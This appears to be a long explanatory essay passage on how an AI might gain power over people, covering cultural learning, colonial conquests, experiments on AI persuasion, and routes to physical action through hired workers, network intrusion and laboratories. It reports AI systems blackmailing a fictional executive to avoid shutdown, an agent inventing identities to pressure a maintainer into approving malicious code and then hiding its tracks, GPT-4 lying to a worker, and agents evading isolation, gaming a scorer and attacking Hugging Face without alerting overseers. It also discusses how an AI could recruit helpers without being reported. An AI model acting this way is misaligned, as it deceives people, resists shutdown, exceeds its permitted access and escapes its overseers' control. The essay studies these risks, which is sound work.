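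The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts much less weight on individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans came to dominate because they learn from one another and so inherit far more know-how than anyone could work out alone. He describes an experiment in which researchers gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at copying a solution someone had shown them.

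Henrich also describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills were stranded in the Australian interior and lived largely on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers didn't follow the full method, and they wasted away even though they ate plenty. They were intelligent men, but they lacked a recipe that others had worked out over many generations.

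Bostrom's own figures fit this explanation. In early prehistory, human productive capacity grew so slowly that it took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and in the modern economy it takes about 90 minutes. Growth is now more than a million times as fast as in 5000 BC, though human brains have hardly changed since then. People gained most of their present power from larger populations, trade, writing and inherited technology.

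Grace applies the point to AI by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. So a machine only as clever as a person would, by itself, achieve about as much as Alice. Whole societies make weapons, so a machine somewhat cleverer than a person wouldn't produce weapons somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

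This is a good objection to the idea that one clever machine would have the kind of power over humanity that humanity has over gorillas. It is much weaker against a large number of machines that learn from one another. Turing noted that machines would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". Ngo expects cultural learning among AIs to matter in going from human-level AI to superintelligence. An AI can also start with much of what people have written down, and whatever one copy learns can reach the others far faster than parents can teach their children a craft. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem shared their ideas in this way. Grace largely accepts this. She guesses that AI systems would easily beat people at coordinating and at using humanity's accumulated information, and so might be better placed to compete than the simple argument from intelligence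 suggests.

She has two reservations. People learn partly by living in a society, through habits, apprenticeships and the use of machines that embody other people's knowledge, and an AI that had only read the internet might miss some of this. More importantly, much of a modern person's power comes from being a citizen, an employee or an owner, and people may refuse to give AI systems those positions. If an AI's earnings go to its owner, the AI doesn't grow richer by working. On her argument, AIs could be very capable, but their power would depend on people's permission, at least at first. An AI could get around the need for permission by deceiving people or, as Karnofsky suggested, by acting through human allies. I therefore think culture changes the species argument more than it defeats it. The argument becomes one about a rival society rather than a clever individual, and that society would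 have to grow inside ours before it could compete with it.

### Apes did not build people

The apes that lived alongside our ancestors had no control over how humans developed. Carlsmith considers this difference more important than the examples of mice and chimpanzees, because people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them. The Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's book mentions the same advantage, that "we get to make the first move." Developers choose the training data and the behaviour to reward, and they can test a system and discard it before anyone else uses it.

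How much this helps depends on whether training produces the goals that developers intend. Carlsmith finds the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training might likewise reward one thing and produce a system that pursues another. But developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect early results and change course, so they should be able to do better if they take the time.

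People also own the power stations that an AI would depend on, whereas gorillas never controlled the food supply of early humans. Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to control machines, though he thought that people would feel humbled even if it worked. A machine with an unfinished task would have a reason to prevent this, but not necessarily the means.

Time is a more complicated difference. Humans took hundreds of thousands of years to become dominant, and no gorilla could have noticed. AI systems have improved greatly within a few years, which gives people less time to respond but also makes the change hard to miss. Africa kept more of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did, and a common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans who were still learning to hunt. Elsewhere, humans were already skilled hunters when they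 arrived, and the animals had never met them. A fast rise in AI ability would be closer to what happened outside Africa. But people can prepare by passing laws and building defences, without waiting for evolution to make them more wary.

### Conquest within one species

Daniel Kokotajlo looked for precedents in humans' conquests of other humans. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he argued that small European forces had conquered large regions within a few years, with only a tiny share of the world's resources and moderately better technology and strategy. An AI might therefore need a smaller advantage than people suppose.

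| Commander | His own men | What he took | Epidemic among the defenders | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | about 500 on landing in 1519, about 900 at the final siege in 1521 | the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people | smallpox, from 1520 | tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other peoples |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532 | the Inca empire, with perhaps 10 million people | probably smallpox, before he arrived | factions in an Inca civil war and peoples under Inca rule |
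| Afonso de Albuquerque | about 1,200 at Malacca in 1511 | the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz | none that favoured the Portuguese | some local rivals and merchants |

In Mexico, disease and indigenous allies probably decided the outcome. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in June 1520 and killed several hundred of his men. Smallpox then killed a large share of the city's population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, Spaniards made up fewer than one in twenty of the attackers, even by a low estimate of the allied army's size. The historian Matthew Restall, among others, has argued that the war was largely between indigenous peoples.

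Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa owed more to surprise, horses and steel than to disease. But an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father a few years earlier and so set off the civil war that split the empire. Pizarro also needed local allies to hold what he had seized, and the last independent Inca state survived until 1572.

Afonso is Kokotajlo's best example of the three, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. His ships and guns let him choose where to fight, and a few well-placed ports gave Portugal great influence over trade. But he didn't conquer India, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. After readers pressed Kokotajlo on the role of disease, he added the caveat that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos and disruption.

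These are also three successes picked from a longer list of expeditions. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida to conquer it, and four of them came back. A fair estimate of how often a small force wins would have to include failed expeditions like his.

Nobody has good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. They had steel, horses and ocean-going ships, and they had learned from decades of conquest in the Caribbean how to take a ruler hostage and exploit local quarrels. So the conquests support the view that a modest advantage can sometimes lead to a takeover, but they don't show that the advantage has to be intelligence. They fit Henrich's account better, since the invaders had mostly inherited these advantages.

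They also show that a takeover can fall far short of extinction. The population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80 to 90% over the following century, mainly through unplanned epidemics made worse by war and forced labour. Yet more than 23 million people in Mexico described themselves as indigenous in the 2020 census. The conquerors wanted living workers, but an AI that could manage without human labour wouldn't have that motive.

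Cortés could recruit his allies only because he could talk to them. At first he relied on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and on a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to join him, as they had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. An AI wouldn't need an interpreter, but it would still have to find people who believed they would gain by helping it.

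## Persuading and manipulating people

Cortés won over the Tlaxcalans largely by offering them the help they already wanted against the Aztecs. People who need others' help can also lie to them, play on their feelings or threaten them. An AI could use any of these methods through a chat window, but the evidence is much better for some methods than for others.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons or information, true or false. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by inventing a deadline that leaves no time to think. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a special case of manipulation, since false information can mislead even a careful thinker. Coercion narrows a person's options, usually with a threat. It can leave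 the victim's judgement intact. For example, an official who gives in to blackmail may have correctly concluded that refusing would be worse.

Some cases fall between persuasion and deception. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to change people's minds, and it learns to give many statistics, a third of them wrong. Nobody has told it to lie, and it may not keep track of which figures are false. A person who repeated the wrong figures would be deceiving listeners if they knew the figures were wrong and persuading them if they didn't, but the chatbot doesn't clearly fit either description. Researchers can count its false claims and measure how much its listeners' views change, but they can't easily establish intent, so they usually treat such results as persuasion. The label matters little for the extinction argument, because the listener acts on the false belief either way.

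### How many people an AI would need

For the argument from persuasion to work, an AI might only need to influence a few people in the right places, rather than everyone. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to hidden code in XZ Utils, a small free program that many Linux systems include. An unknown attacker had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it, while other accounts, probably fake, complained to him about slow progress and urged him to accept help. The attacker came close to gaining a way into a vast number of computers by influencing one overworked man.

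Finding the right person is risky, though, because people who refuse may also raise the alarm. Suppose an AI asks strangers outright to help it escape human control. If *p* is the chance that a stranger agrees and *r* the chance that a stranger reports it, the chance of gaining a helper before anyone reports it is:

*p* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

If one person in a thousand agrees to help and one in a hundred reports the AI, the chance that it finds a helper before someone reports it is about 9%. Asking more people doesn't help, since every extra request also risks a report. The AI would do better to choose people who already sympathise with it or have a grievance against their employer. It could also hide what the help was for, since people who believe they are doing an ordinary job, perhaps for ordinary pay, have nothing to report.

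Slight influence over many people can also matter. Kamala Harris would have won the 2024 US presidential election if about 115,000 (0.7%) of the 16 million voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had switched to her. A system that could move opinion by one point might therefore decide a close election. That would still be far from a takeover, because the winner would have to share the AI's goals and would face courts, rivals and the next election.

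### Changing minds in experiments

The best-known early experiment tested whether talking to an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Science*, 2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. The participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts hardly affect such beliefs.

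Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, compared how well GPT-4 and humans persuaded people in short online debates. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. If a human had an even chance of persuading the opponent, GPT-4's chance would be roughly 65%. Without the personal details, GPT-4's lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The team's 2025 version, with 900 participants, gave almost the same result.

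Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked briefly with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. Lin and colleagues noted that these effects are larger than those of typical video adverts. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

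The models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Models were more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personal details about the listener added less than half a point on average, so the large effect that Salvi's team found may not be typical.

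The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't appear to have made the models more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to make things up persuaded people no better than one without that instruction. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin's, told Science News. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of accurate ones.

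*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, because political opinions have no agreed right answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for steering them to a given answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for either right or wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers got 55% of the questions right, compared with 62% when a human misled them and 70% when they worked alone.

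It remained unclear whether AI could out-persuade highly skilled people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found no consistent difference between models and humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tested newer models against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and prepare for three weeks, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the view in question, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

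Many of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved a little but still lost. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to about 55 words every minute and a half, a pace at which a debater might write.

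| Study | People tested | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | about 2,200 | belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about a fifth | all of it after two months |
| Salvi and colleagues | 820 | odds of moving an opponent 81.7% higher than for humans | no follow-up |
| Lin and colleagues | about 6,000 in the three national elections | 1.5 to 10 points among opposing voters | about a third after more than a month |
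| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after one month, for GPT-4o |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,242 | people followed Claude 68% of the time and humans 60% | no follow-up |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 who answered again later | AI 12.9 points, humans 7.3 | AI 1.9 points, humans 0.4, after 5–10 months |

In most of the studies with a follow-up, much of the effect faded. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted lasting public support, but much less of one for an AI that needed someone to make a single decision within a few hours.

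### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, which takes more commitment than agreeing with a statement in a survey. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause, which suggests that an AI looking for helpers would do better to find sympathisers than to convert opponents.

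In one test in the 2026 comparison with human experts, eighteen professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered people another chance to donate and detected no effect from either.

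AI developers also run tests of this kind. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut's team had 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal in each conversation. In some conversations, the team also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, it used those tactics in 30% of its replies with this instruction and in 9% with only the goal. The model usually changed more minds on policy and investments than printed information did, but telling it to manipulate people brought little consistent advantage. Using manipulative tactics more often wasn't reliably associated with more success either.

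All of these acts took only a signature or a little money. No ethics board would let researchers test whether a chatbot can talk someone into serious harm, so the evidence comes from individual cases. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, and the chatbot had encouraged him when he described his plan. But Chail was mentally ill, and the idea was his own. His case is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a vulnerable person's violent intentions, but not that it can create such intentions in someone else.

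### Attachment to chatbots

Most experiments bring strangers together for about ten minutes, whereas many people talk to the same chatbot every day and some grow fond of it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by AI, reports that more than 60% of participants in a role-play test said afterwards that they had made a personal connection with the chatbot. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT over four weeks. Those who used it most tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. Lonely people may simply use it more, so this doesn't establish that ChatGPT made them lonely.

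People who are attached to a model may act on its behalf without being asked. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users found warm and supportive, with GPT-5. Some users described the change as losing a friend, and after their protests the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Restoring a popular product is an ordinary business decision, but a company or government that wanted to shut down a dangerous system might face similar protests on a larger scale.

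An insider may also become attached to an AI. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient. He tried to get it a lawyer and went to the press, and Google dismissed him. LaMDA was far weaker than current models, and nobody had designed it to win him over. Lemoine's colleagues had access to the same system and were mostly unmoved, but that might not matter if an AI needed only one ally.

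### Blackmail and fake identities

In June 2025 Anthropic published a set of tests in which models handled the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic's researchers had written the story to leave the models few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, so these rates don't predict behaviour in a normal office. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

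A year after the case of the imaginary executive, an AI agent put pressure on a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access, partly so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked outside the simulation for a way to finish the task. It studied the people who maintained a real open-source project, submitted malicious code to them, and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

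The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The attempt resembled the XZ Utils attack, but the agent acted over about four days, not two years. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

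The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. It is less clear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

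The incident is better evidence of what an agent may try than of what it can achieve, because the one maintainer it pressed didn't give in. It also counts against the assumption that an AI would deceive only on someone's orders. As far as anyone can tell, the agent had no instruction to deceive anyone and no goal beyond a test score. Human caution stopped it, but only narrowly in several of the cases, according to UK AISI.

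### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky began using a game to argue that people couldn't make a superintelligence safe by sealing it in a computer and only talking to it. He played the AI, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could let it out. The volunteers had said that no AI could persuade them to do so. In each game, the two players typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win just by continuing to refuse, and Yudkowsky wasn't allowed to offer any real-world reward. He won the first two games. He later played three more for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped.

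The players agreed to keep their conversations secret, so outsiders know the results but not the arguments, which severely limits what they can learn from the games. Yudkowsky might have used a plea that would work on any guard, or he might have argued that a win would make the public take AI risk more seriously, which would be a good reason to lose a game but not to release a real AI. Five games with volunteers already interested in the subject also can't establish how often such persuasion works. They do suggest that people can overestimate their ability to resist persuasion. If a human could win some of these games, a superintelligence would presumably win more, though there is very little evidence to support that inference.

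The games also relied on the assumption that developers would keep a powerful AI isolated. In practice, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and Mythos 5 had internet access from the start of its test.

### How much stronger persuasion could become

People who expect AI to become far more persuasive can point out that models already beat world-champion debaters and that developers can train for persuasion directly. In the 2025 study of 19 models, the researchers wrote a program that picked the most convincing of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The program raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as one version of the far larger GPT-4o. The method was fairly simple, and a company with records of millions of conversations could probably do better.

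People can also influence one another far more strongly than any experiment has tested. In 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, many of them by taking poison on his orders. Others, including the children, had no real choice. Jones had spent years making his followers dependent on him and had moved them to a remote place where he controlled what they heard. An AI companion might make someone dependent on it, but cutting that person off from family, colleagues and news would be much harder.

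One argument that persuasion has a ceiling is that skill seems to add little. In the 2026 comparison, randomly chosen people moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had an average of nearly nine years' competitive experience. The AI did better mainly by making more claims, and people can read only so many. More computing power may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much as the leading models of 2025 would gain only about 3 points. That estimate assumes that larger models will keep persuading in the same way, and a superintelligence might find methods that current models don't use. So far, no experiment suggests that the right words could make an ordinary person do absolutely anything.

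Another limit on AI persuasion is getting people to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then secretly set it to argue against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point, which could be chance, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

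The secret arguments were rare. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40% of the users of the biased chatbot never saw basic income mentioned. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would be only about 0.057 standard deviations, so the need for subtlety probably made the arguments weaker as well as rarer. These results are strong evidence against the fear that chatbots could quietly change a whole population's opinions. They tell us less about an AI trying to get something from one engineer, because it could discuss the engineer's own work every day without seeming odd.

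Distrust gives people some protection once they have a reason for it. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. After people caught it arguing for an answer they were sure was wrong, they followed 61% of its later suggestions, down from 73%. When human persuaders did the same, people followed their later suggestions almost as often as before. Knowing only that a message comes from an AI seems to protect people much less, since studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. They would have little warning if an AI mostly told the truth and lied once, when it mattered.

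In an election, each party can use its own persuasive AI, so rival messages may cancel out. Rival messages are less likely to help someone whom an AI approaches in private, because nobody else knows there is a message to answer. A person's own AI adviser could help by checking claims and pointing out pressure, and GPT-4 Turbo's success against conspiracy theories suggests that a chatbot can be good at correcting false beliefs. But many people would ask the same model that was trying to influence them, or another copy of it. A separate adviser could also become a target. In the July 2026 test, the Mythos 5 agent sent messages intended to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run its malicious code.

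## Acting on the physical world through money, networks and machines

An AI without a body could try to act on the physical world by paying people, breaking into computer networks, operating laboratories and factories, or controlling robots and weapons. People who are new to the extinction argument often object that a computer program can send messages but can't carry a parcel, repair a pump or fire a gun. But powerful people seldom do such work themselves either. A general can order an attack by radio, and a property developer can put up a tower without laying a brick. Like an AI, both depend on people or machines to carry out their instructions.

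### Hired people

An AI with money could pay people to do physical work for it, and it wouldn't need a body to get the money. It could earn money by writing software or trading shares, or it could steal it. In February 2025, North Korean hackers remotely stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

The best-known test of whether an AI could hire someone dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model, which many retellings leave out.

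Two years later, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and could pay Andon's staff by the hour to restock the shelves. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, which it could not do.

By 2026 there were marketplaces built for this kind of hiring. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) noted that bots can do very little beyond the internet and that people were already doing physical tasks for them. On one of these marketplaces, RentAHuman, AI agents can hire someone to collect a package or inspect a shopfront, and the site holds the payment in escrow. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that is the company's own count of people offering to work, not of jobs completed. A Wired reporter who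 signed up in February 2026 earned nothing in two days.

Human cases give a better idea of how far remote hiring can go. In 2024 Russia's Wagner group used the messaging app Telegram to recruit a young British man, Dylan Earl, who then found others to burn down a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Nobody from Wagner had to enter the country. But the police soon caught the men, and a court jailed Earl for 17 years. People can also be used to kill without knowing it. Two women who killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017 said they thought they were filming a television prank. Their recruiters had met them and rehearsed with them in person, which an AI couldn't do.

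An AI with money could probably get many short errands done, including some crimes. A long project would be much harder, because it would need people who turned up every day for months and someone willing to rent a building in their own name. The AI would also have to rely on photographs and the workers' own reports to check the work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Computers control power stations, water pumps and payment systems, so an intruder in the right network can affect the physical world without hiring anyone. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best evidence so far of what AI agents can do to someone else's network. The attackers were the OpenAI agents that, as Gowers noted, had looked for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

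OpenAI had meant to isolate its tens of thousands of agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Some became coordinators and assigned hundreds of others to teams. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and taking full control of one. Early on 12 July most of the agents, including the coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

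The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face had detected the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI was slower to discover its own involvement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected its data, and found evidence three days later that its own agents were responsible.

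At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that would work on every task. They spent the following days trying to make the test's automatic scorer accept it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, and that none of the 1,200 alerted OpenAI. The investigators had six days and a vast amount of data, so they relied on AI to read much of it, and that AI sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

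Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Defense One (2026), called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents behaving in unintended ways. Others blamed OpenAI. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called it negligence. They may be right about the cause, but carelessness doesn't explain how hundreds of agents divided up the work. OpenAI's staff had moved agents between tasks and passed on the best ideas when the agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, but in this incident the agents managed themselves, though only for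 about five days.

Very few runs seem to lead to intrusions like this. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three in which its models had broken into real organisations, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that starts tens of thousands of agents in a single test should expect about one intrusion.

### Could agents take over the internet?

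On 12 September Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The period he gave runs from March to September 2027, so we don't yet know whether he was right.

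Security specialists were mostly sceptical that AI agents could take over the "entire" internet. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify pointed out that the internet is many separate networks using different technology, and asked what taking it over would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched". But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought that swarms of agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers.

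Much of the disagreement is about computing power. An ordinary botnet is cheap to run because the program on each hijacked device is tiny. An AI agent needs a model, and the best models run only on expensive hardware in data centres. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because a company that provides a model can cut off a suspicious user, and anyone who runs a freely available model has to pay for the computing. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Ortutay that very few places in the world could host such systems. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, said that an agent might arrange to run on an outside company's computers, either by paying for them or by using an account whose owner didn't notice. The agent's developer could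 then no longer switch it off, though the hosting company could.

Anthropic published experiments on this question in October. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Anthropic found that models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or fewer could do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves from machine to machine, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. A model of that size takes up roughly 15 to 60 gigabytes, so a good home computer can run one. Anthropic suggested such models might manage the whole process by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown but "not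 zero".

For now, an AI faces a trade-off between capability and spread. The models that can spread widely are much weaker than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and the strongest models can run in only a few places, all of which have owners. The trade-off becomes less severe every year as small models improve. Better defences may offset some of this, but hospitals and water companies can take years to install them.

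The defences are also less certain than they were. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Banks use it to recognise their customers, and phones use it to check that updates come from the manufacturer. Most security flaws are programming mistakes that a program's makers can correct, but these are in the underlying mathematics, so the only lasting remedy is to move to different mathematics.

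The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, written to withstand quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods and will switch their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They haven't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't judge what an attacker could do with the weaknesses. In this case, people were watching what the models found and warned the US government. An AI that made such a discovery while working unsupervised might be able to keep it secret.

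Even an AI that controlled many computers would depend on people to replace failed parts and supply electricity. Staff at many power stations and waterworks can also switch to manual control if they stop trusting what their screens show.

### Laboratories and factories

An AI could use a laboratory to test its ideas and a factory to make things in quantity, without owning either. For more than a decade, "cloud laboratories" have let scientists type instructions for experiments that machines carry out in a distant building. In 2021, Carnegie Mellon University announced a $40 million budget for its own cloud laboratory.

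AI can already direct this kind of work. In early 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed more than 36,000 small reactions, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%. People still prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and monitored the work. The experiments also suited automation unusually well because they involved repeatedly mixing tiny amounts of liquid in slightly different proportions.

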